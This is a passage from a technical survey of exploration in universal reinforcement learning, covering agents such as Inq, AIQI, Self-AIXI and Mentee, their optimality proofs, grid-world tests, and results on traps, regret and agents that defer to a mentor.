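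If the exploration probability shrinks more slowly, the opportunities only need to come later. For 1/√t they can come at powers of four, and for 1/ln t at e^2, e^4, e^8, e^16 and so on, again starting late enough to keep the total exploration probability across them small. Exploring in longer bursts does not help either, provided that the chance of being in a burst at step t goes to zero. The agent remains weakly optimal because the opportunities affect a vanishing share of its time.

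The argument depends on the assumption about the agent's model. A Bayes-optimal agent that gives the true environment 2% weight takes α at the first opportunity without forced exploration, because the possible gain is about 100 times the loss. An agent that gives too little weight to all the environments that predict the opportunities behaves like the agent with the simplest model.

An exploration probability that depends on the agent's beliefs avoids the failure. Suppose that at each opportunity the agent assigns a probability of 0.001 to the true environment and the rest to the one in which α never earns a reward. Trying α would reveal which environment is the true one, for an expected information gain of about 0.011 bits. This gain is the same at step 2,048 and at step 2 billion, so if the agent explores with a probability proportional to it, that probability stays constant until the agent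 has tried α at an opportunity.

### Inq's expeditions

Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, works this way. Its exploration consists of what Cohen and colleagues call expeditions. An m-step expedition is a plan for the next m steps, covering every percept that may occur on the way, and Inq considers the plan with the highest expected information gain for each length m. At every step it may begin an expedition of any length or continue one that began up to m − 1 steps ago. It takes the action that a given expedition prescribes with probability

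min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η × expected information gain },

where η is a constant chosen by the designer and the gain is the one expected when the expedition began. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action.

The first term keeps the total from exceeding 1. An expedition of length m has m stages, so at any step at most m expeditions of that length are open, one at each stage. Together they have a probability of at most m/(m²(m+1)) = 1/(m(m+1)), which equals 1/m − 1/(m+1). Summed over all lengths, this gives

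(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + … = 1.

Inq never commits to finishing an expedition, so to complete one it must draw the same expedition again at every step. It draws a two-step expedition with probability at most 1/12 at each step, so the probability of drawing it twice in a row is at most 1/144.

| Length m | Highest probability at each step | All open expeditions of this length | Highest probability of drawing a full expedition |
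|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/144 |
| 3 | 1/36 | 1/12 | 1/46,656 |
| 10 | 1/1,100 | 1/110 | about 1 in 2.6 × 10^30 |
| 459 | about 1 in 97 million | 1/211,140 | about 1 in 10^3,666 |

Cohen and colleagues concede that this may look inefficient, but they argue that if Inq had to finish long expeditions, its value would plummet infinitely often, as the burst agent's can. After Inq takes the first step of a three-step expedition, the chance that it draws the same expedition again is at most 1/36, and that chance falls as Inq has less left to learn.

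In the earlier bandit, the second arm has a 0.005 probability of always paying 1 and otherwise always pays 0, so one pull has an expected information gain of 0.045 bits. With η = 1, Inq pulls that arm with a probability of at least 4.5% at each step, so it takes at most 22 steps on average to try it. BayesExp, with the threshold used earlier, first tried it at about step 235,000, and Thompson sampling took about 92,000 steps on average. After the pull, new expeditions have zero probability because there is no more information to gain. Expeditions that began before the pull keep their old probability, so a little exploration continues. It fades because only long expeditions can still be open much later, and long expeditions are improbable.

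### Why Inq's exploration dies out at the right time

As with BayesExp, the entropy of the prior limits the total expected information gain. To keep the entropy finite, Cohen and colleagues use weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)) for some ε > 0, which fall slightly faster than those of the universal prior.

Fix a length m, and let ρ be the probability with which Inq follows a new m-step expedition at time t. Inq draws this expedition at all m steps with probability ρ^m. The expected gain from completing it is at least ρ/η, by the definition of ρ. Information gain is never negative, so Inq's own behaviour over these m steps has an expected gain of at least

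ρ^m · ρ/η = ρ^(m+1)/η.

Periods that start m steps apart do not overlap, so their gains add up to no more than the entropy. There are m ways to divide time into such periods, depending on where the first one starts. The expected sum of ρ^(m+1) over all times is therefore at most m · η · entropy. Since the terms are nonnegative and their expected sum is finite, with probability 1 the sum is finite and ρ goes to zero.

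In the true environment μ the bound is larger by a factor of 1/w(μ), as it was for BayesExp, but still finite.

The bound allows a great deal of exploration first. With an entropy of 10 bits and η = 1, the expected number of steps at maximum exploration probability is at most 40 for one-step expeditions, 34,560 for two-step expeditions, and about 50 million for three-step expeditions. The bound grows so quickly because Inq rarely completes a long expedition, and the proof counts only what Inq learns from complete ones.

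The total probability of exploring also goes to zero. Expeditions of length M or more have a combined probability of at most 1/M, which is as small as needed when M is large enough. There are only finitely many shorter expeditions, and the probability of each goes to zero.

For a fixed m, the term 1/(m²(m+1)) is constant over time, so if ρ goes to zero, the expected information gain must also go to zero. Each expedition is the most informative plan of its length, so the expected information gain of every other plan of that length goes to zero too. The same inequality as for BayesExp then implies that Inq's predictions become correct for every m-step plan, including plans it rarely follows.

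Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, plans of 459 steps settle the value to within 0.01. Once Inq can predict the results of all such plans, the Bayes-optimal policy is nearly optimal in μ. Inq also follows this policy nearly all the time. If its chance of exploring is below 0.00001 at every step, it explores within the next 459 steps with a probability of less than 0.5%, so exploration lowers its value by less than 0.005. Both losses go to zero, which proves strong optimality. (The printed proof applies the limit on exploration to possible continuations of the history as well as to the actual one. This is justified because, given the history so far, the expected size of later exploration probabilities also goes to zero with probability 1.)

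In the environment with opportunities at powers of two, Inq's exploration probability therefore cannot vanish at the opportunities until Inq has learned about them, whereas a probability that depends only on time can. The proof assumes only that μ belongs to the class and has positive prior weight, and it covers stochastic environments.

Inq is not computable for the class of all computable environments, because no asymptotically optimal policy for that class is computable. In 2022, Catt listed the exact degree of Inq's incomputability as an open problem and suggested that Inq might be harder to approximate than AIXI. A program can run Inq if the class of environments is finite.

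### Why the horizon must stay bounded

The theorem requires that, for every ε > 0, the effective horizon H_t(ε) has an upper bound that does not depend on t. Geometric discounting meets this condition, but the discounts e^(−√k)/√k and 1/(k(k+1)) do not.

For each fixed number of steps k, Inq's prediction error over the next k steps goes to zero. But the proof does not bound how long this takes, and it may take longer for larger k. Suppose the error at time t were k/(k+t). For plans of 459 steps, it would be about 0.0005 at step 1,000,000 and keep falling, but for plans of t steps it would always be 1/2. An agent with a horizon proportional to t needs accurate predictions for plans whose length grows in proportion to t.

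The last step of the proof would also fail. With the discount 1/(k(k+1)) and ε = 0.01, the horizon at step t is 99t. An agent that explores at step t with probability 1/t would explore about ln 100, or 4.6, times on average between steps t and 100t, even when t is large and the probability at each step is tiny.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that Inq is not strongly optimal with a growing horizon and, more tentatively, that no agent with such a horizon can be strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments. They proved neither claim, and left open whether a modified Inq could succeed. The bounded horizon is a restriction compared with Thompson sampling, which is optimal in mean under every discount function.

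### Exploring at a fixed rate

A designer who accepts a small permanent loss can keep the exploration rate fixed. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee prove that the agent AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction) eventually stays within any chosen tolerance ε > 0 of the optimal value.

AIQI is a model-free counterpart of AIXI, something Catt had listed as an open problem four years earlier. It predicts its own return, which is the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps if it takes a given action now and then follows its usual policy. It does not model its environment or plan. With probability 1 − τ it takes the action with the highest predicted return, and with probability τ it picks an action uniformly at random. This is the ε-greedy rule from bandits, with a constant exploration rate.

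AIQI learns by Bayesian prediction, using a mixture of prediction rules instead of a mixture of environments. It cannot check a prediction until H steps later, when it has seen the rewards. It therefore uses N separate predictors, with N at least H, and each one handles every Nth step, so the outcome of a predictor's last forecast is available before it makes the next. AIQI also rounds each return down to one of M levels.

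The theorem gives sufficient conditions on all these settings. The exploration rate must satisfy

τ ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10.

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, τ must be at most 0.0001, or one random action in 10,000 steps. The returns must cover at least 917 steps and have at least 10,000 levels, and N must be at least 1,307.

These numbers come from dividing ε into five equal parts of 0.02. The first part covers random exploration, which lowers the expected return by at most 2τ at each step and by at most 2τ/(1 − γ), or 0.02, over an infinite discounted future. The second covers rounding the returns, the third covers ignoring rewards more than H steps ahead, and the fourth covers looking only 391 steps ahead in the proof. The fifth allows for remaining errors in the predictions.

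The bound has to cover environments where one wrong action can lose a lot of reward. But in a bandit where one arm gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, an agent with τ = 0.0001 on average picks the worse arm once in 20,000 steps and loses only 0.00005 per step. That loss never disappears, so AIQI is not strongly optimal even in this bandit.

### A predictor that has to include itself

Inq's class must contain the true environment, while the class of each AIQI predictor must contain the true rule for predicting AIQI's own returns. Kim and Lee call this a grain of truth, following earlier work in game theory.

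The condition is circular because the return from an action depends on what AIQI will do afterwards, which depends on its future predictions, which depend on the class of prediction rules. Adding the missing rule to the class may change AIQI's behaviour and so change which rule is true.

Kim and Lee use a known solution, a reflective oracle, which is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that use the same device. It may answer at random in borderline cases, which prevents contradictions. If the class of predictors contains every rule that a program can estimate with the oracle's help, and the environment can also be estimated this way, then the class contains the true rule. AIQI must also be allowed to break ties at random. The theorem covers a large class of environments, but it relies on a device that no ordinary computer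 can provide.

The same approach works for several AIQI agents in one environment. If each has a grain of truth, each one's policy eventually comes within ε of the best response to the others.

AIQI depends on its own exploration more than AIXI does. Hutter's self-optimising theorem shows that AIXI can sometimes use data from another agent's exploration, but Kim and Lee construct a case where AIQI cannot. In their case, each episode lasts H steps. Choosing action 1 at every step earns 1 at the end, starting with action 1 but switching later earns nothing, and starting with any other action earns, say, 0.2.

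Suppose another agent generates the history and completes the full sequence in only 10% of the episodes it starts with action 1. Those episodes then have an average final reward of 0.1, which is less than 0.2. AIQI learns these averages and avoids action 1, although it could earn 1 by choosing that action throughout. It has learned the value of starting with action 1 and then behaving like the other agent. When AIQI generates its own history, the returns reflect its own later choices, and the theorem applies.

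### Adding exploration to Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, lies between AIXI and AIQI. It learns a model of its environment and a model of its own behaviour. It estimates the value of an action by using both models to predict what would follow if it took that action and then behaved as usual.

The original proof that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal assumed, among other things, that the agent's value estimates would be reasonable for actions it does not take. Cole Wyeth pointed out that the proof's assumptions lacked justification. Kim and Lee repair the result by making the agent take a random action with a fixed probability τ. The agent then takes each action some of the time, so they no longer have to assume that its estimates for untaken actions are good.

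The true environment must still be in the class of environment models, and the agent's own policy in the class of policy models. The repaired agent comes only within a τ-dependent tolerance of optimal, so it too falls short of strict strong optimality.

### What goes wrong if the fixed rate shrinks

Kim and Lee do not analyse whether letting τ fall slowly to zero would close AIQI's remaining gap, but one step of their proof depends on a fixed τ.

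Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies that AIQI's predictions become accurate on the histories that AIQI itself produces. To compare itself with the best policy, the agent also needs accurate predictions for other sequences of actions. If there are |A| actions, AIQI takes any given action with a probability of at least τ/|A|, so it takes any given sequence of n actions with a probability of at least (τ/|A|)^n. If b bounds the distance between the predicted and true probabilities along its usual behaviour, the error for a particular sequence of n actions is at most

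2b · (|A|/τ)^n.

With two actions and τ = 0.0001, each extra action multiplies the bound by 20,000. For the 391 steps in the earlier example, b has to fall to about 10^−1,682 before the theorem's guarantee takes effect. This threshold is extremely small, but it is fixed and b goes to zero, so b eventually falls below it.

If τ shrinks, the required accuracy keeps increasing. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem gives no rate at which b falls, so b may never become small enough. A designer would have to lower τ slowly compared with the speed of learning, but that speed differs between environments and the agent cannot observe it.

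With the exploration rate fixed at τ = 0.0001, AIQI takes α with a probability of at least 0.00005 at each of the opportunities at steps 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and so on, so it tries α infinitely often. If the rate were 1/t instead, AIQI would probably never try α at these steps. Even with the fixed rate, the first try may not come until about the 20,000th opportunity, at a step number with some 6,000 digits.

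Inq's exploration probability can shrink to zero because Inq does not have to guess how fast it will learn. The probability of each expedition falls only as the expected gain from that expedition falls. AIQI has no model of the environment from which to calculate such a gain. Kim and Lee suggest that later work could combine AIQI with more sophisticated exploration, such as knowledge-seeking.

### The first grid-world tests

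*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compares approximate versions of several universal agents in simulated mazes on a 10 by 10 grid. At each step an agent moves in one of four directions or stays still, and it observes only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall. One tile contains a hidden dispenser, which gives 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends there.

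The agents used geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of hundreds of steps, but they could not plan that far. They looked 6 steps ahead and estimated the value of each action from 600 random simulations. The results are averages over 50 runs of each agent. In the thesis behind the paper, Aslanides reports that most runs lasted 200 steps.

The agents had one of two kinds of model. With the first, an agent knew the maze and was uncertain only about which tile held the dispenser. With the second, it was uncertain about the contents of every tile, and learning about one tile revealed nothing about the others. The thesis gives the share of reachable tiles that three knowledge-seeking agents visited in 200 steps, with standard deviations:

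| What the agent seeks | Only the dispenser's location unknown | Every tile unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Improbable percepts, linear measure | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Improbable percepts, logarithmic measure | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

The agent that sought information gain explored most with both models. With the first model, it had nothing left to learn once it had found the dispenser, so it wandered at random. The other two stayed at the dispenser because its irregular rewards were the only unpredictable thing left. When Aslanides put a source of random noise next to the starting point, those two agents watched it and stopped exploring, as the theory predicts. Some of the difference between these two agents may come from the planning method, which has trouble with the logarithmic measure because that measure has no upper limit.

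Thompson sampling did worse than the approximate Bayes-optimal agent, although only Thompson sampling has a proof of asymptotic optimality. In 50 runs it never found the dispenser before step 50. When it drew an environment whose dispenser was more than 6 steps away, it found no reward within its planning range and did nothing useful. When it drew one whose dispenser was nearby, it waited on that tile for a whole phase, although 4 steps without a reward would have ruled the tile out with more than 99% confidence. Aslanides and colleagues narrowed the gap by letting both agents plan 10 steps ahead with equal computing time, which favors Thompson sampling because it plans for only one environment at a time.

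Random exploration at a fixed rate did even worse. Aslanides tested Q-learning with a 5% chance of a random action, and its average reward was still negative after 200 steps. The test does not isolate the effect of random exploration, because this Q-learner treated all tiles with the same surrounding walls as one state.

One agent always acted on the simplest unrefuted model, without bursts of exploration. When the dispenser gave a reward every time, this agent checked the tiles in order and outperformed the Bayes-optimal agent, helped by the dispenser being near the start of its list. When the dispenser gave a reward with probability 0.75, the agent stayed on the first tile for the entire run, because no number of failures could strictly refute its model.

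Aslanides also gave the Bayes-optimal agent a prior under which the neighbouring tiles were probably traps. The maze had no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the whole run, as the theory of dogmatic priors predicts.

In the thesis, the two agents that seek improbable percepts collected more reward than the approximate Bayes-optimal agent with the same model and prior. The maze favored both because the dispenser was also the main source of noise, but an exact Bayes-optimal agent should still have had the highest average reward. Aslanides could not explain the result. The thesis and the paper also differ on which model helps the Bayes-optimal agent more. The thesis reports that the agent did considerably worse when every tile was unknown, while Aslanides and colleagues report that it did significantly better. Both report that it explored more.

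### Tests of Inq

Cohen and colleagues added Inq to the same software in 2019 and compared it with BayesExp and Thompson sampling. They used grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 tiles, each with one dispenser that paid a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. They kept the discount, 6-step planning range, 600 simulations and 50 runs used in 2017. They set η to 1 after finding that values up to 1 worked well.

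On the smaller grid, the three agents performed about equally. On the larger one, Inq and BayesExp were still about equal, but both did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference to the planning range. On a large grid, Thompson sampling more often draws an environment whose dispenser is out of range, and then it acts at random, while Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to visit the nearest unexplored tile.

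These tests show that approximate Inq can explore a small maze, but they are little evidence of its strong optimality. The planning range limited expeditions to 6 steps. Even at the highest allowed probability, Inq draws the same 6-step expedition at all six steps only about once in 260 trillion tries, so nearly all the exploration must have come from shorter expeditions. An agent explores a maze like this well if it keeps visiting new tiles, and BayesExp, which is not strongly optimal, does so equally well.

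### Tests of AIQI

Kim and Lee tested a computable version of AIQI on three small problems: rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, simplified three-card poker, and a 4-by-4 grid. This version predicts returns with context tree weighting, a fast Bayesian method that combines predictions from recent histories of different lengths. They compared it with an established approximation of AIXI that uses the same method to model the environment and then plans by simulation.

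AIQI collected more reward than the AIXI approximation in all three problems for the same computing time, averaged over 8 runs. AIQI does not plan, so it takes far less time to choose an action. It took 100,000 steps in each run, while the AIXI approximation took 10,000. Kim and Lee note that the AIXI approximation can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

In these tests AIQI's exploration rate shrank at first and then stayed fixed. Its chance of a random action began at 99.9% and was multiplied by 0.9999 at each step until it reached 1%. By this formula, the chance reached 1% at about step 46,000. AIQI would have taken almost 10,000 random actions by then, and about 540 more in the rest of the run.

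The AIXI approximation had different exploration schedules. At the end of its 5,000-step learning period, its chance of a random action was still about 95% in rock-paper-scissors and about 60% in the other two problems. Some of the difference in reward may therefore come from the schedules.

The theorem does not cover the tested version of AIQI. It requires at least 10 levels of return for any tolerance below 1, but AIQI had only 9 in two of the three problems. In all three, Kim and Lee set N equal to H because they think only the proof needs the longer interval. The experiments show that predicting one's own returns can work in practice with simple exploration, in problems where a random action never does lasting damage.

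### A maze with traps

In another test, Catt put traps in the 10-by-10 maze. Each tile had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every later step. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all explored until they fell into a trap.

Mentee, an agent that sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions, collected more reward on average over 20 runs than any of these three. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee let the mentor act in about 7% of steps. It also did better than the mentor, which made no attempt to stay at a dispenser.

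## Traps, regret and the danger of exploring everything

Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling violated no optimality criterion when they fell into traps in the maze, because no policy could do better from inside a trap. Leike and colleagues warn that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. It even requires the agent to explore them all, because any of them might contain a hidden reward.

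Regret does count the loss, because it compares the agent with one that made the right choices from the first step.

### Heaven and hell

Leike uses a pair of environments from Hutter's 2005 book. In both, the first action sends the agent permanently to either hell, where every reward is 0, or heaven, where every reward is 1. In μ_1, action α leads to hell and action β leads to heaven. In μ_2, the destinations are reversed.

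Suppose a policy starts with α with probability p. Its regret after m steps is pm in μ_1 and (1 − p)m in μ_2. These add up to m, so in at least one of the environments the policy loses at least half of the reward it could have had. Learning cannot help, because the agent gets its first evidence too late to use it. But from the second step onwards all actions are equally good, so every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in both environments.

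*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses the same problem to explain why regret guarantees need further assumptions. An untried action might lead to heaven or to hell, so an agent can neither safely ignore it nor safely try it. The usual assumption for finite-state processes is that they have no traps. With S states and A actions, the worst-case regret of any algorithm after m steps is at least of order √(dSAm), where the diameter d is the expected length of the fastest route between the two states that are farthest apart. A trap makes d infinite.

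### When mistakes can be repaired

Leike and colleagues call an environment μ recoverable if

sup_π | E^{π*}[V*_μ(h_t)] − E^π[V*_μ(h_t)] | → 0,

where π* is the optimal policy for μ. The first expectation is the value available at time t to an agent that has behaved optimally so far. The second is the value available to an agent that has followed some other policy π, possibly the worst one, and now switches to optimal behaviour. In a recoverable environment, the difference between them vanishes as t grows.

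Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discount function. Suppose one place gives a reward of 1 at every step, and a mistake can leave the agent ten unrewarded steps away from it. With geometric discounting and γ = 0.99, the agent loses 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, of the value on the way back. This loss is the same at every time step, so the environment is not recoverable. With the weights e^(−√k)/√k, the loss from the same ten steps falls toward zero, from 4.9% at step 10,000 to 0.5% at step 1,000,000, so the environment is recoverable.

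More generally, if the effective horizon grows without limit, every weakly communicating finite-state process is recoverable, even if the agent sees only part of the state. A process is weakly communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. Under geometric discounting, the environment would have to allow ever faster recovery to be recoverable. A bandit is still recoverable because the agent's past actions don't affect the rewards available later.

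### From optimality in mean to low regret

Leike and colleagues proved that a policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean in a recoverable environment has sublinear regret, meaning that the average loss per step goes to zero. The discount function has to meet three conditions:

1. Every weight γ_t is positive. Otherwise the agent might act badly at steps that do not count.
2. The weights never increase. If they went up and down, the agent could make its costly errors at the steps with low weights.
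3. H_t(ε)/t goes to zero for every ε > 0. With a horizon proportional to t, the agent could keep spending a fixed fraction of its life so far on exploration.

The quadratic discount 1/(k(k+1)) fails the third condition. Geometric discounting meets all three conditions but makes few environments recoverable. The weights e^(−√k)/√k meet all three and make weakly communicating finite-state processes recoverable.

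The proof compares the policy π with π_m, the policy that earns the most in the first m steps. By recoverability, the situations that the two policies reach at a late time t offer nearly the same optimal value on average. π earns nearly that value because it is optimal in mean, and π_m cannot earn more than the optimal value. From some time t_0 onwards, which does not depend on m, the discounted future reward of π_m therefore exceeds that of π by less than ε on average. Writing the undiscounted sum of rewards as a weighted sum of such discounted futures gives

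regret ≤ t_0 + ε(m − t_0 + 1) + H_m(ε) · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.01, t_0 = 1,000 and the weights e^(−√k)/√k, the regret bound after a million steps is about 20,400, or 2% of the highest possible reward. But t_0 depends on the environment and the theorem gives no way to calculate it, so the theorem doesn't give a general rate.

Thompson sampling is optimal in mean under every discount function, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class if the discount function meets the three conditions. The converse of the theorem is false, since the agent that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has only logarithmic regret. The theorem is less useful for Inq, because Inq's proof requires a bounded horizon, which rules out recovery in most finite-state processes.

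Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment can have linear regret, because discounting makes it short-sighted. Suppose it must choose once between a reward of 1 for 69 steps followed by 0 forever, and 0 for 69 steps followed by 1 forever. With γ = 0.99, the first option is worth 0.5002 and the second 0.4998. The optimal agent takes the first and collects 69 in a million steps instead of 999,931.

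### Destroyed or incapacitated

In the heaven-and-hell problem the agent has to gamble only once. Cohen and colleagues asked what happens if the opportunities for disaster keep coming. Their main theorem concerns agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones. It uses these definitions:

- A context is a set of finite histories, for example all those that end with the agent at the edge of a cliff. It is decidable if a program can tell whether a history belongs to it.
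- An event is a set of infinite histories.
- An event E is accessible infinitely often if there are a computable deterministic policy π^E, a decidable context τ, a number of steps k and a probability ε > 0 that meet two requirements. The context τ must occur infinitely often, and following π^E for k steps from τ must each time cause E with probability greater than ε.
- An event that is not accessible infinitely often becomes inaccessible.

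The theorem's one assumption about the true environment μ is that, with probability 1, the agent's value does not keep returning arbitrarily close to 1. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as such rewards do not fill nearly all of its effective horizon.

Under this assumption, with probability 1, every event E either happens or becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues apply this to the event that the agent is destroyed, and call the agent incapacitated if that event becomes inaccessible. They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined, so it could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it perceives.

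The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it stands at the edge of the cliff infinitely often but jumps only n times. Let ν be an environment that matches μ until the agent has jumped n + 1 times, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable because μ is computable and the context is decidable. Since the agent never makes the extra jump, it behaves in ν exactly as in μ, and by the No Heaven assumption its value eventually stays below 1 by some margin. But whenever it stands at the edge, jumping would have a value of 1 in ν, so the gap exceeds the margin infinitely often and the agent is not strongly optimal in ν.

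This rules out every finite number of jumps, so with probability 1 the agent jumps infinitely often. The same argument extends to longer sequences of actions by induction. If the agent completes the first m − 1 steps of a sequence infinitely often, it must also take the last step infinitely often, because that step might lead to a reward of 1 forever.

The agent therefore completes the k dangerous steps infinitely often if destruction stays accessible. It survives N separate attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero as N grows. With ε = 0.01, its chance of surviving 459 attempts is less than 1%.

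(This last step needs an addition. An agent might break off an attempt whenever a percept warned it of danger, so that the attempts it completed were the safe ones. If a program can recognise E, the lemma also covers this case. Having just received a warning is itself a context, and if it recurs forever, the agent must sometimes carry on regardless.)

### A gap in the version for weakly optimal agents

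Cohen and colleagues state a similar theorem for weakly optimal agents, which requires the dangerous context to occur regularly, meaning in a positive share of all time steps in the long run. Their proof works if a single action can cause the event, but the induction fails for longer sequences. It shows that the agent completes the first m − 1 steps infinitely often, but this may happen so rarely that the agent could refuse the last step every time without affecting the average gap.

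Comparing values directly proves part of the result. Suppose the agent stops completing an m-step sequence, and let ν give reward 1 at every step from the next completion onward. Under geometric discounting, starting the sequence is then worth at least γ^(m−1) in ν. If this exceeds the agent's own value, the gap is positive every time the context occurs, and the agent is not weakly optimal. An agent with γ = 0.99 and a value of 1/2 must therefore keep completing sequences of up to 69 steps. Longer sequences would not be worth starting even if completing them gave reward 1 forever, so this argument does not show that the agent must try them.

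Cohen and colleagues also say, without proof, that Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling try everything even where the No Heaven assumption fails. They list Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, although Leike and colleagues had proved only that it is optimal in mean.

### Where the theorem does not apply

In a bandit or a maze without traps, destruction is never accessible, so the agent counts as incapacitated from the start although nothing has happened to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that "incapacitated" does not suit a chess program. But they argue that a person or an autopilot would have to lose a huge amount of capacity before destruction became inaccessible, since mental hospitals regard even a pen as a means of self-destruction. However, a fence along a cliff would also make jumping off inaccessible, and the agent could still do almost everything else. The theorem is therefore alarming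 only for environments where losing access to destruction means losing much else too.

The fixed ε also matters. Suppose the nth jump destroys the agent with probability 1/(n+1)². An agent that jumps infinitely often then survives forever with probability 1/2, by the same calculation as for the ε-greedy schedule 1/t². Because the risk eventually falls below any positive ε, destruction becomes inaccessible by definition, and a surviving agent counts as incapacitated.

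The No Heaven assumption fails in a bandit with an arm that always gives the maximum reward of 1. An agent that has found this arm can stop exploring, since nothing could be better. Designers can make the assumption true by reserving the highest reward for outcomes that never occur.

The theorem sets no time limit. Inq completes ten-step expeditions so rarely that exploration alone might take more than 10^30 steps to lead it into a disaster ten steps away. Traps one step away are a more immediate danger, as the maze showed.

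The result also depends on how much the agent considers possible. It has to keep jumping because it considers some environments in which the next jump leads to heaven. In the discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objected that nobody needs such exhaustive exploration in real life, because the laws of physics will not change tomorrow. Cohen replied that we can only be pretty sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. According to the paper, one of its authors thought as a boy that he might be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it troubled him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

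### Assuming safety or accepting ignorance

Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake, either because the environment lets it return to any state or because its designers reset it at regular intervals. Cohen and colleagues compare this with the assumption that noise follows a normal distribution. An algorithm that wrongly assumes normal noise often performs only slightly worse, but wrongly assuming recoverability can lead to catastrophic failure because the algorithm disregards the possibility of catastrophe.

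Other designers give the agent enough prior knowledge to stay safe. According to Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, some tell the agent in advance which actions are catastrophic, while others give it a fully safe policy and also reset it periodically.

A designer can also give up asymptotic optimality and use a Bayes-optimal agent such as AIXI, which stops exploring once it is certain enough, as *From AGI to ASI* points out. Such an agent takes irreversibility into account. Suppose a familiar arm always gives a reward of 1/2, while an untried arm gives 1 forever with probability p and otherwise destroys the agent. Trying the new arm is worthwhile only if p is above 1/2. The threshold was about 1% when a bad pull lost only one step of reward. If the opportunity keeps recurring and the No Heaven assumption holds, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments must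 eventually try such an arm, however small p is.

How cautious a Bayes-optimal agent is depends on its prior, though. Cohen wrote in the online discussion that it handles the trade-off between learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal agent, but that nobody can say it will strike the right balance. He suggested that "parents" could guide such an agent towards situations where the trade-off is less severe. The paper compares this to how parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly free of irreversible dangers, so that a child who explores may break an arm but not a neck.

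### An agent that leaves exploration to a mentor

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose, never explores on its own. It normally takes the Bayes-optimal action, and otherwise lets a mentor, who may be a human, choose. The probability that it defers to the mentor at time t is

β(h_t) = Σ_m Σ_k 1/(m²(m+1)) · min{1, (η/m) · G_{m,k}}.

Here m runs over all lengths, k runs from 0 to m − 1, and η is a constant the designer chooses. G_{m,k} is the information Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor's control. The weights are the same as Inq's, so the total cannot exceed 1. With η = 0.1, an expected gain of 0.28 bits from a single step adds 0.5 × 0.028, or 1.4 percentage points, to the probability of deferring.

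Inq plans the most informative expedition it can find, which may be deadly. Mentee instead predicts what the mentor would do and estimates how much it would learn from those actions about the environment and the mentor's policy.

Cohen and colleagues prove two results about Mentee, assuming that the effective horizon is bounded, Mentee's priors have finite entropy, and its classes of environments and mentor policies contain the true ones. With probability 1, the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor goes to zero, and Mentee's value eventually falls no more than an arbitrarily small amount below the mentor's. The first result holds because finite entropy limits how much there is to learn, as it does for Inq. Once Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how well the mentor would do. It can also predict its own results, and it chooses the policy with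 the highest expected value, so it cannot keep doing noticeably worse than the mentor and, unlike a pure imitator, may do better.

The guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current situation, so it has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality. It still holds if Mentee falls into a trap, because the mentor could do no better from inside it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, poor generalisation could still lead to its destruction.

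Mentee's designers prefer to let the mentor veto dangerous actions if the mentor can recognise them. They intended Mentee for complex environments, where a mentor may never take some dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet may not recognise the danger when an agent begins that sequence.

### Counting catastrophes

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures safety directly. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of all payoffs is the probability of avoiding it altogether. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The goal is for both total regret and the fraction of steps at which the agent asks for help to go to zero as T grows.

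The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that taking the action the mentor would choose for a similar input increases the risk by at most a constant L times the distance between the inputs. For example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer.

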